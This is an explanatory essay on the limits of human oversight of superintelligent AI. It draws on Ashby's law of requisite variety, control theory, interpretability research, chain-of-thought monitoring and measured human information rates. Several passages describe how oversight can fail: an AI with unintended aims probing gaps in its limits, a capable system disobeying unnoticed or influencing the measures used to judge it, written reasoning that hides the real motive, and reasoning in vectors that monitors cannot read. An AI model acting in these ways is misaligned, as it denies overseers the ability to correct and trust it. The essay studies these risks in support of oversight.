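# Can humans keep up with superintelligent systems? Limits of bandwidth, repertoire and learning on human oversight

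## What it would mean for humans to keep up

Human oversight of artificial intelligence makes people responsible for what an AI system does. The overseer, a person or group, judges the system's work and corrects or stops the system when it goes wrong. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, find that oversight or control is central to the European Union's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST and the OECD's AI principles. Oversight is fairly simple while the overseer understands the work at least as well as the system does. It gets harder as systems improve, and it is hardest with a superintelligent system, one that greatly outperforms the best humans across most intellectual work.

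Suppose a bank uses a team of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little help, to maintain its payment software. The agents produce thousands of changes a day, and one reviewer has to approve them before they go live. Her ability to review them depends on the information that reaches her, which engineers measure in bits. One bit is the information a person gains by learning which of two equally likely options is true. If half of all changes were faulty, learning whether a particular one was faulty would give her one bit. Her bandwidth is the rate, in bits per second, at which she can receive information and use it in a decision.

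She also has a repertoire, the set of distinctions she can reliably make and act on. If she can tell a rounding error from a security hole but cannot tell one sort of security hole from another, she will treat both sorts alike, however long the bank gives her to read. Whether her repertoire can grow depends on learnability, meaning how many examples, how much explanation and how much computation a learner needs to acquire a concept. Suppose the agents' decisions depend on a pattern in payment traffic that engineers have no word for. A competent engineer could learn it in an afternoon if that took forty examples, but would never learn it if that took forty million.

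### Following, verifying, steering

"Keeping up" with the agents could mean that the reviewer understands why they wrote a change as they did, well enough to catch a wrong step in their reasoning. It could also mean that she verifies the result. For example, payment software must never create or destroy money, and she can check that the totals balance without following the reasoning behind the code. Or it could mean that she steers the agents. She decides how fast payments should clear, which accounts the agents may never touch and above what amount a transfer must halt, and she leaves the rest to them.

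A person who cannot follow a system's work may still be able to verify and steer it. Company directors routinely do this with engineers whose calculations they could not reproduce. But verification covers only the properties that someone thought to check. Confirming that a bank's totals balance, for example, does not rule out a hidden way into customers' accounts. Steering requires setting the right goals and limits before the system acts.

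Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight by timing. Control works before or during operation to prevent failures, while oversight reviews what has happened or sets policy. (An overseer in the broad sense used here may do both.) Their example of control with nobody watching is the fuel injector pump, which runs too fast for any person to follow but stays within limits that engineers fixed in advance. This works because engineers can describe every situation the pump will meet. Where they cannot, somebody has to judge cases as they arise. Manheim and Homewood are sceptical of the common practice of having a person approve decisions that a computer has already made, which they say adds only "a veneer of human oversight". To do better, the reviewer would need to know the system's inputs and outputs, its parts and how they interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change.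 She would not need to follow each decision, but with a superintelligent system this would still be a great deal to know.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

One argument that a slow person cannot control a quick machine goes back to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out its central theorem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as a game for two players, a disturbance and a regulator. The disturbance picks a row of a table. The regulator sees the row and responds by picking a column. The outcome is the cell where the two meet, and the regulator's goal is to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible, ideally one. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator always picks the same column, different disturbances give different outcomes.

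Suppose the agents' work can have any of eight faults and the reviewer has two standard repairs. The letters stand for the state of the software after the repair.

| Fault | First repair | Second repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | e |
| 2 | b | f |
| 3 | c | g |
| 4 | d | h |
| 5 | e | a |
| 6 | f | b |
| 7 | g | c |
| 8 | h | d |

If she uses the first repair on faults 1 to 4 and the second on faults 5 to 8, the software always ends in a, b, c or d. She cannot reduce the number of outcomes below four, because each letter occurs at most once in each column and so can be the outcome for at most two of the eight faults. In general, with *r* rows and *c* columns, at least *r*/*c* outcomes remain.

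Ashby's other version uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)

Eight equally likely faults carry 3 bits of uncertainty, and a choice between two repairs can remove at most 1 bit. At least 2 bits remain, equivalent to four equally likely outcomes. This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby summarized as "only variety can destroy variety", meaning that a controller can reduce the variety of outcomes only by varying its own responses.

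The short formula describes a regulator that always answers the same disturbance in the same way. The full version, with D for the disturbance, R for the response and E for the outcome, is

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

where H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. The proof is short. The joint uncertainty of D and R splits in two ways, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R). By the assumption about columns, H(E|R) is at least as large as H(D|R). And H(R) + H(E|R), the joint uncertainty of response and outcome, never exceeds H(R) + H(E). Chaining the three gives the result.

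The extra term, H(R|D), matters when the reviewer doesn't know which repair to choose. If she picks between two by tossing a coin, H(R) is one bit, but so is H(R|D), and the two cancel, so she regulates nothing despite having two responses. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* states this as a separate principle, that a regulator needs both a variety of actions and the knowledge of which one fits. An equivalent form of the bound is H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R), where I(D;R) is the mutual information, the number of bits the response carries about the disturbance.

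Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel, and he gave readers an exercise about a general. The enemy has ten divisions, each of which can vary its movements by a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to the general, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours in a code that carries two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, far less than the enemy's ten million. Even with perfect intelligence, the general could not issue enough orders, because he can dictate only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day.

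### What a bit of knowledge buys

Decades later, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a bound of much the same shape for physical systems. They compared a controller that acts without looking at the system (open-loop control) with one that looks first (closed-loop control). If ΔH is the amount of entropy the controller removes, X the state of the system and C the state of the controller, then

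ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

Each bit of information the controller gathers about the system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without observing the system.

Their simplest example has a single switch, which is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and a controller that can either leave it or flip it. If the controller acts without looking, the switch is still equally likely to be at 0 or 1 afterward. If it looks first, it can leave a 0 alone and flip a 1, so the switch always ends at 0, and one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty. The bound also applies over time, because some systems generate new uncertainty as they run. If every available action doubles the spread of possible states at each step, the controller needs at least one new bit per step to stop the spread from growing, and a large store of old knowledge can't substitute for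 that bandwidth.

The bound applies to a single closed-loop action, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states, so a controller that acts many times can remove more entropy in total. Touchette and Lloyd also note that low entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient. For example, payment software that reliably sends every customer's money to the same wrong account has no uncertainty in its behavior, but it is not under control.

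### The case that control must fail

Together, these results support a short argument for pessimism. A more capable system can do more things and do them faster. Each may need its own response. The overseer's bandwidth and repertoire stay roughly fixed, because the rates at which people take in information, which psychologists have measured, do not rise with the machine's. So the variety in outcomes that she cannot remove must grow, until her decisions hardly affect what happens.

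The second step, that each thing the system does may need its own response, is the weak one. Imagine the agents make 10,000 changes a day and the reviewer can settle 200 yes-or-no questions in that time. If every change were as likely to be harmful as harmless, the day's output would hold 10,000 bits of uncertainty, and she could remove two per cent of it. If each change instead had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful, the day's output would hold only about 114 bits, and 200 well-chosen questions would be enough to identify the harmful changes.

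Each question would have to give the reviewer a lot of information, though. Reading changes one at a time yields about 0.011 bits per reading, so 200 readings give her a little over 2 bits. The answer to "Is there anything harmful in this batch of 700?" would give her almost a full bit, but no person can answer that without reading the batch. The theorem allows her to succeed if the changes are sorted before she sees them, which at this volume will be done by another machine.

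Ashby allowed for differences that do not matter. A regulator protects the "essential variables", such as an animal's temperature or, for the bank, its customers' balances and their privacy, and it succeeds if these stay inside an acceptable range. The four outcomes in the table might all be acceptable, in which case two repairs are enough. One of his exercises concerns a butler who expects one of three guests. The first drinks sherry or wine, the second gin or brandy, and the third red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits the first and third guests and gin suits the second, so two drinks are enough for all three, and the butler only needs to find out whether the second guest has come.

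Nor do disturbances always give different outcomes when the response stays fixed. If each outcome occurs *k* times in a column, the bound falls by log *k*, a quantity usually written K and called buffering:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) − K

In the reviewer's table, four repeats of each outcome in a column would reduce the minimum to a single outcome. So the popular version of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as whatever disturbs it, does not hold in general. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a bacterium as a counterexample. It can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements, yet this is enough for it to find food and escape poisons in surroundings far more complicated than itself. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) goes further, calling the law a "limited tautology" that can lead designers to overlook other ways of building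 a controller. Ashby would have agreed that it is a tautology, since he wrote that the law does not depend on experiment and is a theorem about how entries can be arranged in a table. Whether the law applies to a real situation therefore depends on whether that situation fits the table, which the law itself cannot settle.

A stop button is the extreme case of buffering. Its column has the entry "nothing goes live" in every row. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give the hand brake as an example of open-loop control, since it works the same way whatever the vehicle is doing. The reviewer can stop the agents without knowing which of the eight faults she faces, or even whether there is one. But the bank then loses the work, and the button helps only if stopping the agents also stops everything they have set in motion.

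The comparison with bacteria is weaker here because a bacterium does not face an opponent looking for its weaknesses. An AI system with aims its overseers did not intend might look for whatever the limits fail to cover, and buffering that absorbs nearly every random fault may absorb none of the faults that a capable opponent selects. Ashby contrasted the tortoise, whose shell blocks blows without distinguishing between them, with the fencer, who wears no armour and has to read each thrust as it comes. Limits on what agents may touch work like the shell: they spare the reviewer many distinctions, but someone has to know in advance where an attack is possible.

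She could also wait for small failures and learn from them. A thermostat works this way, responding to a cold flask only after the water has begun to cool. Ashby showed that such a regulator can never be perfect, because the better it holds the outcome steady, the less information it receives. It can still be good enough where harm comes in degrees, since small errors then give warning of large ones. A few misdirected payments, for example, would show her where to tighten the rules. But she would learn nothing from a failure without smaller precursors until it was over, and failures of this kind make superintelligent systems a special worry.

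### Amplifying the overseer

The law applies to the whole regulator, which can include machines. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) imagined a man who needs a plumber and makes a one-bit choice between the two he knows, Brown and Green. When he chooses Green, his secretary finds the number among 50,000 in the directory, so his one bit determines her selection of 15.6 bits. Ashby compared this to a stoker, who keeps a factory running by shovelling coal, although his own muscles could never drive it. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, is a recent scheme that uses a similar idea.

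Applied to government, the idea lets people set the targets while a machine searches for an arrangement that meets them. Ashby's sample targets were fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten crimes of violence a week and an income of at least £500 a year for every family. This is pure steering, and it answers much of the pessimistic case, because the people setting the targets need far less bandwidth than the machine meeting them. Elsewhere Ashby had reckoned that a dictator's power to regulate a country is that of one man, "and no more". Yet *An Introduction to Cybernetics* also proves that if a perfect regulator takes its target from a separate controller, the controller has complete control over the outcome, whatever the disturbances.

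The proof assumes that the regulator obeys. A secretary asked to call a plumber usually does, and the person who asked soon finds out if it was the wrong one. A superintelligent regulator might not obey, and people might not find out when it did something else. The targets are also a problem, because a regulator could meet all three of Ashby's by locking up a large part of the population. Ashby noted that how much people select by naming targets depends on the other conditions they could have named but didn't. The machine decides whatever they leave out.

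### Must the minds be comparable?

Ashby's law concerns quantities of information, while political theory raises doubts about whether the overseer is in any position to judge. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern are roughly equal in mental ability. John Rawls required that citizens be able to follow the reasons for the exercise of power. Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if they can contest interference, which requires them to recognise when it is arbitrary. Joseph Raz set a weaker condition, under which an authority may be legitimate even if nobody can reconstruct its reasoning, provided that people can assess its record.

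Rost tests this on an imagined superintelligent system that holds limited public authority and honestly tries to carry out its mandate. Rost compares the system to a central bank, which also knows more than the legislators who oversee it. With the help of staff economists, legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. If the bank is secretive about its reasoning, its leaders still have to answer questions and its governor can still lose the job, so a weakness in one check doesn't disable the others. But all the checks depend on the legislators' ability to evaluate the bank for themselves, and they would all fail without it.

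This affects steering most, which Ashby's amplifier was supposed to make easy. To judge a system by its record, people must compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and a powerful system may change the world so much that no one can make the comparison. It may also predict which measures people will use to judge it, and influence those measures. Rost describes a regress in which people need good measures to judge independently, but may need the abilities they lack to tell whether the measures are good. This is still a remote worry for the reviewer at the bank, because the meaning of an account balance hasn't changed. It is a much more immediate worry when the target is something like the fairness of lending or the stability of the financial system.

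Rost considers the objection that the argument is circular, since tests drawn from democratic theory are bound to fail an entity that by definition no human can match. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. Central banks largely pass on accountability, while a secret sentencing algorithm partly fails on legitimacy, so the tests are not rigged against everything. The argument is still circular in a smaller way. Rost calls the gap between minds "radical" from the point where overseers can no longer judge well enough to sustain the checks, so it follows almost by definition that the checks fail beyond that point. Rost leaves open where that point lies for a real system on a real task. It may differ between tasks, and Rost suggests confining such a system to areas where people can still assess the outcomes.

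Much also depends on why people cannot follow the machine. Rost separates opacity, where people lack the tools to see its reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of it and still not follow. A diligent reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion because judge and reader think in the same way. The sentencing algorithm was opaque only because its developer claimed a trade secret. Better tools can remove opacity, and Rost concedes that if opacity is the real obstacle, the failure of legitimacy becomes a technical problem that engineers might solve. Rost expects a superintelligent system to be incomprehensible because its advantage would come from operations no human mind can perform. That does not follow for every task, since the agents might beat the reviewer merely by working faster or trying more alternatives, and still reach a result whose justification she could read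 in an hour.

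## What there is to inspect in a machine's reasoning

The reviewer at the bank can look at three things: the agent's final output, here a change to the payment software; its written reasoning, or chain of thought, produced while working towards that change; and its activations, the numbers its neural network computed along the way. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence.

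The output matters most, because only what the agent does can harm customers. But if the code change contains a back door, the code alone may not show whether the agent put it there by mistake. The agent's written reasoning or its activations might show that. The activations produced both the reasoning and the code, but there are far more of them than anyone could read.

### From activations to one token

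The agents run on a language model, a neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector using information from earlier tokens. The model then uses the last vector to score every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token. It adds that token to the text and reads it as input when producing the next. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes the step from vector to token as a collapse, because the vector may represent several plausible next steps, or real doubt between them, and the chosen token records only one.

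DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is old by now, but its dimensions are public. It has 61 layers and vectors 7,168 numbers wide, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Zhang and Su (2025), in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*, give its exact vocabulary, 129,280 tokens, and count 16 bits for each activation. So for each token:

61 × 7,168 = 437,248 numbers

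437,248 × 16 = 6,995,968 bits

log₂ 129,280 ≈ 17 bits

DeepSeek-V3's layers output about 7 million bits for every token the model reads or writes, while the token itself can carry at most 17. The ratio is more than 400,000 to one, even without counting the numbers computed inside each layer. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower ratio, about 2,700 to one, because it compares a token with a single vector in a narrower model. The same comparison for DeepSeek-V3's last layer gives 114,688 bits against 17, or about 6,750 to one.

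Suppose an agent built on this model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and then a change of 600 tokens.

| What the reviewer could inspect | Tokens | Raw size, at most |
|---|---|---|
| The change | 600 | 10,000 bits |
| The written reasoning | 20,000 | 340,000 bits |
| Layer outputs for both | 20,600 | 144 billion bits (18 gigabytes) |

### How much of this is information

These figures measure storage, most of which holds no information in Ashby's sense. Once training has fixed a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it computes), the activations at any token depend only on the text up to that point, so anyone who has the weights and the full text already has, in principle, all the information in the activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for nearly all possible weights, different texts also produce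 different final vectors. The proof treats activations as exact numbers, and rounding could in principle make two of them coincide, but the researchers found no such case in billions of comparisons on six models. They also wrote a program that recovers a text from its activations by trying candidate tokens at each position until the vector matches.

The activations are still worth inspecting, because entropy doesn't measure the work it takes to draw a conclusion. An engineer with a program's source code, for example, has in principle everything needed to know whether it contains a bug, but may take a week to find out. The activations are the intermediate results of a calculation that the model has already done and that the reviewer could never do herself.

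In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much usable information a single vector can hold. They left a language model's weights unchanged and adjusted one input vector until the model could reproduce a given text from it. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model, uses vectors of 2,048 16-bit numbers. That is 32,768 raw bits, enough in theory for about 1,900 tokens, but the limit in practice was about 512 tokens of a book. After subtracting what the model could have predicted without the vector, they estimated that the vector contributed about 2,100 bits, or some 6 per cent of the raw figure. With random words the limit fell to 316 tokens, but the vector contributed nearly the same number of bits.

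The figure of 17 bits a token is also too high. Grammar and sense make most text predictable, and the book passages in this experiment work out at roughly 4 bits a token. Layers also repeat much of the output of the layers below, so it makes sense to count only one. If 6 per cent held for the last layer of DeepSeek-V3, its vector could carry about 7,400 bits, roughly 2,000 times the token's 4 bits rather than 400,000 times. This is a rough guess and probably still too high, because the researchers searched for vectors that held as much as possible, and a model in ordinary use need not fill its vectors. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) add in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* that some of what a vector holds may be noise or accidental correlation.

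A different measure gives an even smaller figure. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that the activations of six small models vary along only 19 to 22 effective dimensions, 1 to 3 per cent of the models' width. Such estimates need careful interpretation. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) points out that a model with a finite vocabulary can reach only a countable set of internal states, and the strict mathematical dimension of such a set is zero. A low dimension also does not limit how many things the activations can stand for, because even a one-dimensional curve can pass through any number of points.

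### More features than dimensions

A single activation rarely stands for anything a person would recognise, so researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that appear to stand for something, such as French text or a security hole in code. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a model 7,168 numbers wide could have at most 7,168 features. Models seem to represent more features than this by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, which is called superposition.

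A model can represent more features than it has dimensions because few features are active at once. For example, three features can be represented in a two-dimensional plane by arrows of length 1 from the centre, 120 degrees apart. The reading for each feature is how far the model's current point lies along that feature's arrow, with negative readings set to zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, which become the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are active, each with strength 1, their arrows add up and the final readings are ½, ½ and 0, which are the right features at half strength. If all three are active at strength 1, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0.

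Wide vectors leave far more room for nearly perpendicular directions. If a million directions were drawn at random in 7,168 dimensions, every pair would be within about five degrees of a right angle. A model can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, with only a little interference, as long as only a small share of them is active at any moment. This makes the vector harder for a reviewer to read, because each number in it mixes contributions from a great many features.

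A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a small, separate network that researchers train on one layer's vectors, in two steps:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Here x is the model's vector, and f is a much longer list of feature strengths. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, W, V, b and c are numbers that training adjusts, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from the features alone. Training minimises

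‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each vector from few features. Without the second term, it could copy x by using thousands of features, and no single feature would mean much. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the passages where it is most active. They can test the label by turning the feature up inside the model and checking whether the output changes as expected.

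The largest published efforts date from 2024. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes an autoencoder with 34 million features for one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* describes one with 16 million for GPT-4. Some of Anthropic's features were for security vulnerabilities and back doors in code, which the reviewer would want to know about. Researchers choose the number of features before training starts, so neither figure is a count of what the model contains. About 65 per cent of the 34 million features never became active in Anthropic's tests, which leaves roughly 12 million in use.

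### What the autoencoders miss

Fewer than 300 of Anthropic's features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the layer's activations. The unexplained share, up to 35 per cent, may matter more than its size suggests. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 was about a tenth. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that the conversion into computing power is rough, but agreed with the main point. Bushnaq also warned that an autoencoder might miss half the features, or even nine-tenths, and still reduce the model's accuracy only slightly, since most tokens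 are easy to predict. This is a serious problem for an overseer, because missing a feature that matters once in a million tokens hardly affects the average.

The autoencoder still finds too many features for a reviewer to read. With 300 active features per token, the agent's 20,600 tokens would produce about six million readings from a single layer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even short transcripts produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or word choice. The company's researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole reply before training the autoencoder. In one test, a model said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95 (the correct answer is 88). The ordinary autoencoder's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged one's most active feature concerned wrong answers to number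 puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the reply 77 per cent of the time. But they were less useful for picking the matching reply out of ten, with 74 per cent accuracy against 95 per cent for the ordinary features, because averaging loses detail.

By 2026 two leading research teams had given up a complete account of a model as their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, with measurable results. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long tried to decompose models into parts that people could interpret and now favours work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The Anthropic team still uses sparse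 autoencoders for narrower jobs, such as finding out what was active when a model misbehaved. One newer tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), turns activations into sentences.

### Why written reasoning is easier to audit

The reviewer needs no special tool to read written reasoning, because it uses words she already knows. A 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows about 42,000 words, according to a figure cited in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). She can search the text, check one step against another and show a suspicious line to a colleague. Another AI system can read it too, and it is now typical for one AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text, according to AISI's *How AI systems are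 becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

The way these models are built also makes them rely on the text for hard problems. While DeepSeek-V3 works on a token, each layer can draw on what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. Information moves up through the layers and forward along the text, and it can return to the lower layers only as a chosen token that is fed back in as input. A calculation that needs more steps in sequence than the model's 61 layers allow must therefore pass through the text at least once, but a shorter one can finish within the layers and leave no written trace.

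A model's written reasoning may be incomplete even when every sentence in it is true. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) describes ordinary written reasoning as often incomplete, selective or unfaithful, meaning that it does not match the process that produced the answer. It cites evidence that a model's internal states indicate whether its answer will be correct before the relevant reasoning appears in the text. Researchers can then stop the model early with little or no loss of accuracy, which suggests that the remaining text contributed little to the answer. An agent might write that it made a change because a balance check failed, when the actual reason was something else. A reviewer can still use such an account to find errors, whether or not the false steps affected the answer. But she can't treat the absence of a bad motive in the text as proof that there was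 none.

AISI's pre-release tests of recent models indicate that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In May 2026 the institute warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these properties have since weakened faster than the institute anticipated. Developers have noticed this too. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

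### Reasoning in continuous states

Some research models do part of their reasoning without text. A method called Coconut, which *The Weight of Silence* describes, takes the vector from the last layer and feeds it straight back in as the next input, where the vector for a chosen word would normally go. Zhu and colleagues write the difference as one missing operation. With *x* or *z* for the model's current vector, *S* for what it has stored from earlier steps and *y* for the next token, ordinary reasoning is

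yₜ₊₁ = Decode(Transform(xₜ, Sₜ))

and reasoning in continuous states is

zₜ₊₁ = Transform(zₜ, Sₜ)

Without the decoding step, the model can carry several possibilities forward at once. This can beat written reasoning on problems that involve exploring many branches or backtracking, according to *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) tests a design that passes internal states from one token to the next and finds that it often reaches an answer with less written reasoning. The effect was smaller after the model had trained on instructions or seen worked examples, possibly because the examples came from models that reason in text and the model learned from them to write everything out again.

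This would remove the part of the record that the reviewer can read. She could still store the vectors or recompute them from the weights, but she would again have only lists of numbers and the tools for interpreting them.

Work by Chen and colleagues gives some reason to think that these tools could succeed. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to solve school mathematics problems by reasoning in vectors instead of written steps. When they rewarded it only for the final answer, it did no better than a version with no intermediate reasoning. The training signal hardly reached the later vectors, which drifted away from the model's representation of words. Training worked much better when the researchers replaced written steps with vectors a few at a time and had the model predict the written steps that remained. They then trained a separate decoder to recover the written steps from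 the vectors. Across the models they compared, those whose vectors preserved more of the written reasoning also solved more problems. But these models had learned their reasoning from written steps, and a far more capable system that found its own way of reasoning might have no written steps for a decoder to recover.

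## How fast people take in and act on information

The reviewer can use only as much of a model's text and vectors as she can take in during a working day. Psychologists have measured human information rates since the early 1950s. They count the outcomes a person can reliably choose between, take the logarithm to base 2 and divide by the time the choice takes. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, the neuroscientist Markus Meister applies this method to a typist, who could type any of roughly 1,000 strings of letters in the next second. Since log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10, the rate is about 10 bits per second.

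The answer depends on which differences count. Striking a key a millisecond late changes nothing in the typed page, but striking the wrong key does. The full formula therefore subtracts variation that has nothing to do with the task:

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

Here A is the person's action and C is the context (the task and everything the person has done so far). H(A) measures how varied the actions are, and H(A|C) measures how much of that variety the context leaves unexplained. H(A|C) is zero for a typist who makes no mistakes. The difference between the two terms is the mutual information from Ashby's bound, so a person's information rate also limits how much they can regulate.

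### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements from laboratories, workplaces and competitions, and put the overall human rate at about 10 bits per second. For an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, the calculation is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that a character of English text carries only about one bit. A character would carry five or six bits if all the dozens of keys on a keyboard were equally likely, but English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. *Information Theory and Language* describes a later study in which Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii asked 683 people to guess the next character in English texts. They estimated about 1.4 bits per character, or 1.2 for the best guessers.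 Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random characters. Most people are slower than the typist in the example. A Finnish team found an average of 51 words a minute among 168,000 volunteers, according to The New York Times (2024), or about 4 bits per second at one bit per character.

Perhaps the fingers are the slow part. To test this, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, since they take in the information first and move afterwards. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so a player has to take in 65 bits to know which one it is. Tommy Cherry, who set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, inspected the cube for about 5.5 of them:

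65 bits ÷ 5.5 s ≈ 11.8 bits/s

Cherry had to remember the cube for only a few seconds. People in memory contests have to remember for much longer, but they take in information at similar rates. The record holder for memorising a shuffled pack of cards looked at it for 12.74 seconds and had to wait until five minutes after first seeing it to start recalling the order. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the rate was nearly 18 bits per second.

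| Activity | What the estimate counts | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key for a lit lamp | One choice among up to ten lamps | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | Where each piece goes | about 7 |
| Moving the arm between targets | Best 20-second spells in the laboratory | 10–12 |
| Listening to a presentation | 160 words a minute | about 13 |
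| Playing StarCraft professionally | Up to 1,000 actions a minute | 10–17 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 52 cards in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 7 to 9 letters each time the eye rests | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | Syllables | 39 |
| Naming objects flashed on a screen | Usually two objects in half a second | 30–50 |
| Light receptors in one eye | 6 million cells at 270 bits/s each | 1.6 billion |

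Zheng and Meister consider many of these figures reliable to within a factor of two, and some are less precise. For Tetris, they assume 36 possible placements and three or four pieces a second, which would give 16 to 21 bits per second instead of the 7 in their table. Still, no human activity in the table exceeds 50 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. Zheng and Meister call the ratio between sensory input and behaviour, about 100 million to one, possibly the largest unexplained number in brain science. They find no good explanation for why thought is so slow when a single neuron can transmit 10 bits per second.

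At 10 bits per second, a person who never slept would take in about 32 billion bits in a hundred years. The layer outputs, or activations, behind just one of the agents' changes and its reasoning take up 144 billion bits. Most of that is storage rather than information, but the size explains why nobody proposes that people read activations directly.

The limit also applies to the whole person, because people pursue one line of deliberate thought at a time. Someone at a party can follow only one conversation at a time, and chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. A reviewer with ten agents on ten screens therefore has to divide her attention among them, and loses some of it whenever she switches.

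### Why the figures for speech and reading differ

The figure of 39 bits per second for speech comes from CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, which compared 17 languages. A syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits, depending on the language. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable say more syllables per second, so the rate stays near 39 bits per second. That takes nearly eight syllables per second at 5 bits each, or about five at 8 bits each.

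This method leaves out much of what a listener can predict from context. Bergey and DeDeo (2024) accounted for context in *From "um" to "yeah"* by running a language model over a large collection of recorded English conversations. The model estimated how surprising each word was, given up to 128 preceding tokens, or more than half a minute of talk. The word "protein" is surprising on its own because it is rare, but much less so at the end of a sentence about why people should eat more fish. Across about 55,000 uninterrupted stretches of twelve words, speech averaged 4.04 bits per word and 13.2 bits per second, a third of the earlier figure. The true rate would be even lower if people predict their friends' words better than the model does, which they may, since they can also see gestures.

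The number of bits in a message depends on what the receiver already expects. A reviewer who knows the bank's software well can predict most of a routine change, so it gives her few bits. An unfamiliar design holds more bits per line, and she will probably have to read it more slowly. Speakers also slow down for surprising words. Bergey and DeDeo found that a word lasting 100 milliseconds longer than average carried about half a bit more surprise. This suggests that oversight will get slower as machines' ideas become stranger, even if the machines write no more words.

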